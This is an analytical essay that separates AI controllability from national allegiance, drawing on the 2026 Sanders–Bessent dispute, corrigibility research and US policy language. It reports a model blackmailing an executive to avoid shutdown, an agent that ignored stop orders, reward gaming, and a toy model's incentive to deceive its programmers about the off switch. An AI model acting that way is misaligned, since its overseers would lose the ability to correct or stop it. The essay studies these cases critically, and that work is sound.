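# Whose AI and Whether It Can Be Controlled: National Allegiance as a Substitute for AI Safety

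## Two dangers that are both called AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In political debate, the phrase covers two different fears. Some people fear that nobody will be able to control advanced AI, whoever builds it, while others fear that a hostile or authoritarian state will build it and succeed in controlling it. Judging the first danger requires knowing whether developers can stop and correct their AI, while judging the second requires knowing who the developers are and whom they answer to. In policy debate, people often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other.

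A dispute in Washington in April 2026 is an example. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had invited four scientists to speak at the Capitol on 29 April. The Institute for AI International Governance (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing gives the event's title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". Two of the speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). They were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

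Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders before the scientists had spoken. Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026) dates the criticism to 27 April. In a post quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Bessent accused Sanders of bringing in foreigners to instruct Americans on AI regulation. He wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was any nation other than the United States setting the global standard. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders dismissed the criticism, telling reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could too.

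The full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* makes clear that Sanders feared AI smarter than people would escape human control. He said this would be bad for China, the United States and everyone else. He used Bessent's phrase too, saying he had read that Trump and Xi might discuss "AI safety" at their coming summit and calling that a good start.

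So both men were in favour of AI safety, and their claims do not contradict each other. Nobody may know how to control a very capable AI, and the world may also be worse off under Chinese rules for AI. But Bessent's word "real" turns the danger he describes into a reason to set Sanders's aside. On a kinder reading of the post, his worry about standards could be an indirect worry about control, since whoever sets the standard decides how strictly developers must test their systems. But Bessent gives no hint of what the American standard should require, so an American standard that required nothing would meet his condition.

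Much of the wider criticism was also about who was speaking. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*, Representative Pat Harrigan pointed to Tsinghua's ties with the Chinese Communist Party. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and he mainly objected to discussing them with an adversary. That objection has some force, since people who advise the Chinese government may well have reasons to want American developers to slow down. But the two speakers from North America were more pessimistic than the Chinese speakers. Tegmark thought the risk of ending civilization was "a lot higher than 20%" if development went ahead without regulation, and Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acted. Zeng agreed that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people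 in nearly every field) was dangerous without evidence that anyone could keep it safe, but he told Krueger that he pictured the future quite differently.

In September, Sanders went on to announce a bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In June, Bessent was still calling China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026), but by October he was planning to propose to Beijing a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

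### Why developers can be unsure of their own AI

Developers don't write modern AI as a list of instructions, so they may not know what it will do, which helps explain the fear of losing control. Programmers did work roughly that way on the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Tegmark told the panel that they had put the intelligence in themselves. Developers now start with a fairly simple mathematical structure that contains an enormous number of adjustable values. They feed it huge amounts of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values repeatedly until the outputs score well. Tegmark calls this growing. The result is a very large collection of numbers, with no line stating a goal that an engineer could look up or correct.

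Developers can watch how a system behaves, but the same behaviour can come from different aims. Suppose a company trains a model to write secure programs and grades each program with automatic tests. A model that aims to write secure programs will pass, and so will one that aims to pass the tests. The two behave identically on the graded tasks until some trick turns up that satisfies the tests but leaves the program insecure. More testing of the same kind does not help much in telling them apart.

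Some researchers try to find a system's aims by directly studying the numbers inside it, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark organised what he called the first really big conference on it. He told the panel that he had since left the field because developers were much closer to building something they could lose control of than to understanding it. Krueger recalled asking a workshop full of researchers whether anyone thought they had solved the problem, and nobody raised a hand. A show of hands is weak evidence, and both men argue publicly for tighter limits on AI. But they claim only that the problem remains open, and a developer could refute that by producing a method that solves it.

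Uncertainty about an AI's aims would matter less if AI only answered questions, because a person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do with it. But an AI agent can send messages and run programs itself, sometimes for a long time without anyone checking. Krueger gave the example of a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to tidy an inbox. The agent began deleting all the emails and kept going while the researcher repeatedly typed orders to stop. The stakes were tiny, and the failure had nothing to do with which country the agent came from or whose side it was on.

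Greater capability makes this kind of failure harder to contain, because a more capable agent can do more before anyone notices and may be better at getting round the people who would stop it. Tegmark cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently clever one has a reason to resist, even if its designers never gave it a wish to survive. Tegmark also described an experiment in which a model learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock, found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and threatened to expose him. The experimenters had not told it to blackmail anyone. The experiment shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

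### Loss of control, misuse and the principal

The standard definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. It covers scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's definition required only "no clear path to regaining control", according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that wording.

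The difference is small but can matter. Suppose an AI gets loose, nobody can see how to stop it for a week, and then somebody finds an easy way. That week counts as a loss of control under the older wording but perhaps not under the newer one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the newer wording because it reserves the term for catastrophes. Governments, however, have to act during the week, before they know how it ends. The broader definition is therefore more useful for policy: loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

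The word "anyone" distinguishes loss of control from theft. If spies steal a model and put it to work, its owner has lost it, but the spies control it. Loss of control means that nobody is in charge, and the AI need not be in charge either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could make people lose control without any AI gaining it. Loss of control also doesn't have to start with an accident. People could deliberately release a highly autonomous system, a possibility that the Singapore Consensus includes.

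In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named two ingredients of a loss of control: capabilities that would let a system undermine human control, and a propensity to use them that way. It found early signs of the capabilities, but not at the level a loss of control would require, and reported that experts differ greatly on how likely that outcome is. By August, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported incidents in which their models went rogue, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). "Went rogue" is a looser term than "loss of control", and an incident that a company can end and write up afterwards falls well short of either edition's definition. But the February assessment predates these incidents, so it would be rash to rely on it heavily.

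Misuse is harm that people do through an AI that works as they intend. The 2026 report separates it from loss of control. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control), and broad effects on society such as lost jobs. A foreign army that uses AI to plan an attack is misusing it, and so is a domestic gang that uses it to rob a bank. A model's American origin does not prevent misuse. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that in May 2026 American officials were worried about criminals and terrorists turning Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the financial system.

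An AI's principal is the person or body whose instructions it is meant to follow. The principal may be a company, a customer or a government, but a country's government is not automatically the principal of a model built there. Here, an AI is under its principal's control if the principal can direct, stop and correct it. A finer distinction is whether the AI merely obeys or also aims at what its principal wants.

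### Who builds it, and whether it stays under control

With these terms, the two fears fit into one table. The rows show who built the AI, and the columns show whether its principal keeps control of it.

| | Stays under its principal's control | Does not stay under its principal's control |
|---|---|---|
| Built by one's own side | It does what its principal wants, and whatever harm it does comes from the orders. | It acts against instructions, and the people who built it cannot stop it. |
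| Built by the rival | It carries out the orders of a hostile state, for instance in surveillance or war. | It acts against the rival's instructions, and the damage may not stop at the rival's border. |

Bessent's danger is in the lower left. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, described it in the Fox News article when he accused China of using advanced computing to strengthen a surveillance state. Sanders's danger fills the right-hand column. Xue argued for treating that column as one problem when he told the panel that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

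Someone who judges an AI's safety by its allegiance, meaning the country or government it is built for, answers to or speaks in favour of, substitutes allegiance for control as the test of whether it is safe. This test uses only the rows of the table. It classes the bottom row as dangerous, which is fair for both cells, and the top row as safe. That may be right for the upper left cell if the principal gives decent orders, though Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* noted growing unease among Americans about AI-powered surveillance at home. It is wrong for the upper right cell, because the test overlooks the danger of an AI that is ours but out of control.

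Bessent's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee shows how easily this happens. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," he said, in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In the left-hand column that is plainly true. But "have" assumes that somebody has it, and in the right-hand column nobody does. Tegmark made the same point more rudely when he said that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "gets the honor of being the ones that lose control of earth". His version takes for granted that the winner will not have solved the problem of control by then, which nobody can know. The table needs much less than that. It needs only some real chance that one's own developers will fail, and the three companies that reported rogue models by August are all American. (It doesn't follow that Chinese models are better behaved.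 Companies differ in how much they publish.)

Reading by columns alone would also be a mistake, because someone who cared only about control would have to call a perfectly obedient tool of repression safe. Sanders mentioned surveillance in his opening remarks, but the panel spent little time on what a government might do with an AI it controlled completely. One reader commenting on the Pekingnology transcript complained about this and wanted to hear about political elites using AI to make their rule permanent.

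So nationality is relevant to AI safety, but asking whose AI it is can also hide whether it is safe. The question helps when the danger lies in the orders the AI is given, because the builder's identity is then good evidence of what those orders will be. It might also help us judge whether the AI can be controlled, if one country's developers take more care than another's. But the care would then be what makes the AI safer, and somebody would have to check that the developers had really taken it.

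## Control, obedience, alignment and allegiance

We can know that a principal controls an AI without knowing what the AI aims to do, whether that aim is good, which country the AI works for, or whether the principal has any right to give it orders. People who call an AI safe because it is American, or unsafe because it is Chinese, are usually guessing at several of these things from its country alone.

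### Obedience, intentions and values

Obedience is doing what one is told, and it concerns only outward behaviour. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who asks a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because a workout would be good for him. Explicit control produces the most literal obedience, but few people would want to ride in a car that stops in the middle of a highway.

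The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "intent alignment" for roughly what the rest-stop car has. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined it as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". The rest-stop car is intent-aligned even if it guessed wrong and the passenger was only feeling sick, because it was trying to do what the passenger wanted. A car that drives people where they want only because complaints lead to retraining is not intent-aligned, even if it goes for years without a mistake. Since it is debatable whether a machine can try to do anything, "trying" here means whatever in the system determines what it does when nobody is checking.

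Christiano's definition puts no condition on who "you" are or on what you want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI could be aligned with, and some of them do add conditions. Suppose a mayor tells an AI to bring down the city's crime figures:

- Aligned with his instructions, it does what he said, and deleting half the police reports would be enough.
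- Aligned with his expressed intentions, it understands that he means fewer crimes.
- Aligned with his revealed preferences, it goes by his conduct. If he has spent his career chasing re-election, it helps him with that.
- Aligned with his informed preferences, it does what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts.
- Aligned with his interests, it does what is objectively best for him, which might be early retirement.
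- Aligned with values, it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

The literal-minded AI at the top of the list has a real precedent. Gabriel cites an agent that researchers trained to score highly in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

Much technical work tries to close the gap between what people tell an AI to do and what they intend. Gabriel supports that work but doesn't think it is enough, because the intention can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. The mayor may sincerely want to reduce crime but plan to do it by locking up everyone in one neighbourhood. An intent-aligned AI would help him draw up the arrest lists. Better information might not change his mind, since a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still have cruel aims.

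Value alignment is therefore a separate property. An AI has it when its conduct fits values that are defensible in themselves, whatever its principal wants. This is stricter than Gabriel's wording, which lets a society define what the AI ought to do. Under his wording, if a society's official morality approves of persecuting a minority, an AI that joined in would count as aligned. A government that speaks for the nation could then call its AI value-aligned on that basis alone. Gabriel recognizes this problem and asks whether the beliefs that count should be one person's, one society's or the world's. He proposes looking for principles that people with very different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. The stricter definition can be used without settling every ethical question, because it only needs to give a clear answer in some cases, including the persecution of a minority.

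### Accepting correction

Developers may give an AI the wrong aims, so they want it to let them correct the mistake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper sets four minimum conditions. The AI must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report that they have broken. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other AIs.

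An AI can be corrigible or obedient without being both. A corrigible AI could refuse a task and still let its programmers change it, while an obedient AI could carry out every task for years and then resist the order to shut down.

Soares and colleagues use a small model to show why adding an off switch does not solve the problem. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. It scores points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed number of points for shutting down if somebody does. It always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

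An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button if the AI leaves them alone. The AI could instead deceive them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either tactic distracts the AI from its work and reduces the work's value to 9 points. The AI's expected scores are as follows.

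| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Deceive them so they don't press | Alarm them so they do press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If shutting down earns too little, the AI deceives the programmers so that it stays on. If it earns too much, the AI does something alarming, and possibly very dangerous, to get itself switched off. With these numbers, the AI does best by leaving the programmers alone if shutting down earns between 7.75 and 10.25 points, because neither trick is worth the effort. Tricks that take less effort would narrow that range, so the safest choice is to make the two rewards equal. But an AI that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it when it breaks, and repairing it was one of the four conditions.

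Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) suggests giving an AI five separate objectives in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and, last, doing its task. Because the order is strict, no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Even if the mathematics is right, developers can't simply write those objectives into a trained model and would have to find a way to get it to hold them in that order.

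*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the right response to a shutdown request may also depend on the circumstances. An AI that is landing a plane should probably land it before shutting down. But someone has to decide which circumstances justify an exception, and too many exceptions would leave people with little ability to shut the AI down.

The table of scores and the AI's reason to deceive don't depend on who the programmers are, and would be the same in Beijing and San Francisco. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls corrigibility an "amoral" target because it requires only that people can correct the AI, without specifying what they should correct it towards. An AI that a dictator's engineers can shut down whenever they like meets the 2015 definition as well as any other AI.

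### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* considers control from the perspective of the people who have it. They are in control if they can set and reliably achieve attainable goals that won't come about by themselves. This requires four things. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working routine of observing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of their organisation's parts, including its machines, must fit the goals of the whole.

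By this standard, a ministry that can switch its AI off at any moment may still not be in control, for instance if the AI does its job badly and nobody in the ministry notices. People might also be in control without directly controlling every AI around them, if they still achieve the things they care about. Control over the AI itself, meaning the power to direct, stop and correct it, is narrower and easier to test.

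### Allegiance and legitimacy

Allegiance has three sides: whom an AI's developers build it for, whom it answers to and whom it speaks in favour of. For a loyal civil servant all three are the same, but for an AI they may differ. A company could build a model for customers all over the world, keep final control over it at headquarters and train it to be patriotic in conversation.

It can be especially hard to determine who an AI answers to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user may all have a claim on the same agent, and that choosing between them is partly a political decision. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models lists three principals: the company, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. Where they disagree about safety, the company's official decision-making prevails. The US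 government is not on the list, though Anthropic acknowledges that it must comply with regulation. So an American model need not answer to the government the way an American soldier does.

Legitimacy is a principal's rightful authority, under law and public accountability, to give an order. It depends on the order as well as the principal. An elected government, for example, has the authority to collect taxes but not to cancel the next election. Anthropic suggests judging an attempt to use or gain power by whether it uses means widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press hold it in check, and whether it happens in the open. The company adds that existing law may fail to prevent abuses, so a lawful order can still lack legitimacy.

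*Trustworthy Agentic AI* defines a corrigible agent as one that defers to legitimate principals, in contrast to a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Most people would want an agent that is corrigible in this sense, but the definition is troublesome because a coup could turn a corrigible AI into a submissive one without changing anything inside it. The 2015 definition doesn't have this problem, and it separates whether people can correct an AI from whether they should be the ones to do so.

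Anthropic asks its model to judge whether the people controlling it are legitimate. If the model is stolen, the thieves are not legitimate principals, and it is supposed to stop supporting their efforts to oversee and correct it. It is also supposed to refuse to help with an illegitimate grab for power, even if Anthropic asks. These are Anthropic's intentions and do not show how the model behaves. Withdrawing support is useful if the model really has been stolen, but a model that wrongly concluded this would stop cooperating with the people entitled to correct it. Somebody who wanted that to happen could try to forge the evidence. Anthropic partly guards against this by preferring that the model raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own.

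### Five test cases

Five invented cases show how an AI system can have some of these properties and lack others. One case involves an open-weight model, whose developer has published its adjustable numerical values so that anyone can download, run and retrain it.

| Case | Under control? | Obedient? | Intent-aligned? | Value-aligned? | Allegiance | Legitimate orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
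| Surveillance system that serves a dictatorship perfectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The dictatorship | No |
| Chatbot that voices national values while aiming at something else | Unknown | So far | No | Unknown | Its own country, in what it says | Yes |
| Assistant that refuses an unlawful order | Mostly | No | Not with whoever gave the order | Yes, on this order | Its own country | No |
| Chinese open-weight model that an American agency has retrained | Untested | So far | Unknown | Unknown | Formerly China, now the United States | Yes, if the agency keeps to the law |
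| Benevolent AI that nobody controls | No | No | It has no principal | Yes | None | Nobody gives any |

The surveillance system is an engineering success. It does what the regime wants, for the reasons the regime would want, and its operators can correct it at any time. Everything wrong with it comes from the purpose the regime uses it for.

The chatbot would do very well on a test of allegiance, because it learned to praise the constitution when its developers rewarded answers that did so. But suppose it actually aims to keep people talking for as long as possible. Questions about national values would not reveal this, just as the graded tasks did not expose the model that aimed only to pass its tests. Nobody knows whether the chatbot is under control, because nobody has yet tried to correct it in a way that would make people talk to it less.

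The refusing assistant is hard to classify. Its principal can still stop and retrain it but cannot direct it to do this one thing, so the refusal takes away some control. If the principal can retrain the assistant to comply, the refusal only obstructs people who lack the authority to order retraining. If not, the principal has lost some control, and whether that is welcome depends on how often the assistant is right about the law. A middle option is to require outside approval before anyone removes the refusal, which divides control between the principal and the approving body.

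The agency can change much of the Chinese model's allegiance by retraining it on new data and running it on its own servers. Americans now operate the model and can train it to speak in favour of American policy. But suppose the original model tended to hide failed tests from its operators. Training it on American history would probably not change that habit, though it might reduce it or make it worse, and the agency would have to run tests to find out. The original developer may also have planted a hidden loyalty, so that the model's allegiance has changed less than it seems. That possibility is a good reason to care where a model comes from and to inspect it for concealed behaviour, which the agency would need to do in any case to know whether it can control the model.

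A benevolent AI in charge of people would be the gym-bound car on a larger scale. Yampolskiy observes that losing control to an AI means people are no longer in charge, which need not mean extinction. If the AI left people free to choose their goals and helped achieve them, they might keep much of what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* means by control. Things could therefore turn out well with no human control over the AI at all. Relying on that is still a poor plan, because the judgement that the AI is benevolent may be wrong, and people who discovered the mistake could not correct it.

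### Control is always somebody's control

A defender of the allegiance test can reply that this sorting hides the most important fact about control, which is that somebody always has it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise treats control as relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. Saying that an AI is "under control" leaves out who controls it. If the Chinese Communist Party does, many Americans will feel that they have already lost control, and they will see no reason to be pleased that the off switch works. On this view, who controls an AI is part of the control problem from the start and cannot wait until engineers have dealt with the rest.

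Control requires a controller, and a full description of any safe AI would have to say who that is. But whether anyone can stop an AI is a separate question from who should be able to, and one can answer no to the first without any opinion on the second. Someone who would much rather have Washington than Beijing holding the off switch still needs the switch to work, because the choice of controller matters only if someone can control the AI.

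A defender of national allegiance would also be right that developers can make control depend on identity, as Anthropic tries to do so that its models won't obey people who steal them. Engineers then have to know whose orders count before they can build the mechanism, so deciding whom the AI should obey is part of the technical work too. But identifying that principal doesn't make the mechanism work. A model could correctly identify its principal and still have a reason to deceive that principal about the shutdown button.

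The builder's identity could also matter where nobody has control. If an AI permanently acts on its own values, those values matter a great deal, and the people who trained it may have influenced them. Choosing the builder might then be the last choice people get to make. This is the best argument for caring about nationality even in a loss of control, but it assumes that developers who failed to keep control still gave the AI the values they intended. That could happen, but it is a strange thing to rely on, because keeping control and instilling values both depend on developers being able to shape what an AI aims at.

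Having a controller doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, as the surveillance system shows. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety, because if they keep control they can give malevolent orders, and if an AI overrides them they have lost control. That follows only if "people" means whoever is giving the orders. Courts, elections and divided authority can reduce the danger from those in charge without handing the decision to a machine. How well they would restrain a government with very capable AI is much less certain.

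### Which humans "human control" means

Researchers who worry about losing control can make the opposite mistake by saying that AI must stay under "human control" without specifying which humans. Yampolskiy frames the problem as how "humanity" can remain safely in control, but in practice some office or company gives the orders, and the rest of humanity may have no say.

This habit also appears in earlier alignment research. *Corrigibility* refers to "the programmers", and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator. That is a sensible simplification in a mathematical model, but in politics it leaves out most of what people disagree about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences, goals and well-being or also those of others whom the AI affects,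 which for the surveillance system means the entire population.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes between the control that individuals have over their lives, the control that organised groups such as governments have, and the control that humanity has as a whole. One can increase while another decreases. A government that uses AI to watch every street may achieve its goals more reliably, while the people it watches become less able to pursue theirs. The usual definition of loss of control leaves this out because it covers only AI that no one controls, and so excludes AI controlled by a single dictator.

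Better alignment could make the problem worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AI with general, human-like intelligence poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AI of the same kind creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. An AI that faithfully serves whoever controls it is more useful to a tyrant than one he can't rely on. Anthropic makes the related point that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. If AI does that work, human control of AI may mean control by very few people.

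Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, in principle, some approaches to alignment need not raise the risk of misuse, and they particularly emphasize good governance. They do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment, and that seems right. An unreliable AI is a bad defence against tyranny because it might fail everybody else as well as the tyrant.

Researchers also cannot simply make AI controllable first and then load in whatever values they like. Gabriel calls the idea that they can the "simple thesis", and he doubts it. Many developers train AI to collect as much reward as possible, which resembles the moral theory that one should produce as much happiness as possible. It may be harder to train such a system to respect rights, which rule out doing certain things to a person however much good would come of it. If so, a technical choice made to keep AI under control could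 favour some values over others, and the people who would have objected may have had no say in it.

A demand for human control needs to specify which humans are in control. A secret-police chief who can switch off his AI would satisfy a rule that AI used in policing must stay under human control. To exclude him, the rule would have to specify who may give the AI orders, who can overrule those orders, and how the public would find out about them.

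## How nationality came to stand for safety in official and company language

In 2023, the best-known public warnings about AI didn't mention a rival country. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as AI professors from Chinese universities. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who mainly feared terrorists with AI-designed weapons could also have signed it. But the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use as an immediate problem and warned separately that future AIs themselves could threaten human existence.

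In November 2023, governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England named both dangers in one sentence. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they wrote that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", without saying which humans' intent they meant. China is listed as a participant alongside the United States, so it too accepted a text that treats control as a problem for everyone who builds advanced AI.

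In a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman asked which people would control AI, whereas the Bletchley governments had worried about whether people would control it at all. He described one future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, and another in which authoritarians use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. But people control AI in both of these futures, and a third possibility is that nobody does. The statement he had signed the year before suggests that he took something like this possibility seriously.

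The two positions can be reconciled. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman also argued that the world could minimise AI's risks only if the democratic vision prevailed. Perhaps he thought the right side had to win first and could deal with the other dangers afterwards. One of his four proposals was international norms on developing and deploying AI, which might well include safety tests. Even so, a reader who took "no third option" literally would conclude that an American lead is enough to deal with AI's risks.

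### The official vocabulary of 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He then warned that hostile foreign adversaries were using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and said that countries that worked with such regimes were chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". VOA (2025) observed that he never named China, although he seemed to be warning other countries against working with it.

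The danger Vance described was misuse by a hostile government. He did not call this "safety", a word he used mostly for regulation he disliked. He also criticized American AI, complaining about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American systems would be free of ideological bias. But he was objecting to what those systems depicted, and the same objection could apply to a system under perfect control.

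A month later, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wanted AI built on democratic principles to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", meaning AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. These principles included a free market, freedom for developers and users who follow technical safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens. The last principle would restrain the US government as well as China's.

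OpenAI's case against the Chinese company DeepSeek mixed two kinds of complaint. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law could make the company hand over user data. These are reasonable worries about whom DeepSeek answers to. But OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud, and it attributed this to the party's attitude towards American intellectual property. Weak safeguards would explain the difference at least as well, and an American model with weak safeguards would give fraudsters the same help.

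OpenAI's proposals would have reduced some outside checks on American models. The company asked for federal protection from state laws on the security of the most advanced models for companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership. Its example was California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI argued that such laws could weaken America's position because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That may be true, but the same objection applies to almost any American rule that makes American developers prove they can control their AI, so treating it as sufficient would rule out nearly all such rules.

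The same submission asked for looser copyright rules, a request Meyer (2025) covered in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #11*, accused the company of "full jingoism in the first paragraph". OpenAI was not alone in playing down existential risk, as Zvi had also criticised Anthropic's submission for pushing it aside.

OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop reported that its main role looked much the same, while Carvao (2025) saw the new name as evidence of a deeper shift from long-term risk towards speed and competition. The duties listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* partly support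 both views. The centre still evaluates American models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. But its duty to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" refers to adversaries' systems. An American model could also behave covertly if its training had gone wrong, and a test of its capabilities might not reveal that.

The Action Plan followed in July and opens by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also instructs the renamed centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, paraphrases this as alignment with party directives, but the original wording is narrower. A model could repeat the party's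 talking points without following its directives, and it could also sound neutral while following them. The plan uses "alignment" to mean agreement in what a model says, which is the easiest part of allegiance to test and to fake, rather than intent alignment or value alignment.

In the same part of the plan, the White House told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". So it also examined American models for politics, but by a different standard. It did not treat them as harmless in other respects either. *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praises the plan for recognising that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks", and these could come from American systems too.

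By 2026, some officials were describing the rivalry in moral terms. At a Hudson Institute event in June, Senator Jim Banks called the competition "a moral race" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain. He compared AI to the spider that gave Peter Parker his powers. In that comparison, AI empowers whoever gets it, and the only concern is the recipient's character.

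Mast also argued, more practically, that if America is six days ahead, it can use a new model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its computer systems, whereas if China is six days ahead, it could exploit them. Who has the model clearly matters for that kind of danger, but the argument holds only if the model follows instructions during those six days.

In May, Trump postponed an executive order on AI oversight because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" in the race with China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models before release. So officials who talk about beating China do sometimes agree to have American models checked.

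### The step that does not follow

Most of these speakers made only part of the argument. Put together, their statements suggest a chain of reasoning in four steps:

1. A rival government could use AI to do harm.
2. So the rival's AI is dangerous.
3. So the danger of AI lies in the rival.
4. So our own AI is the remedy.

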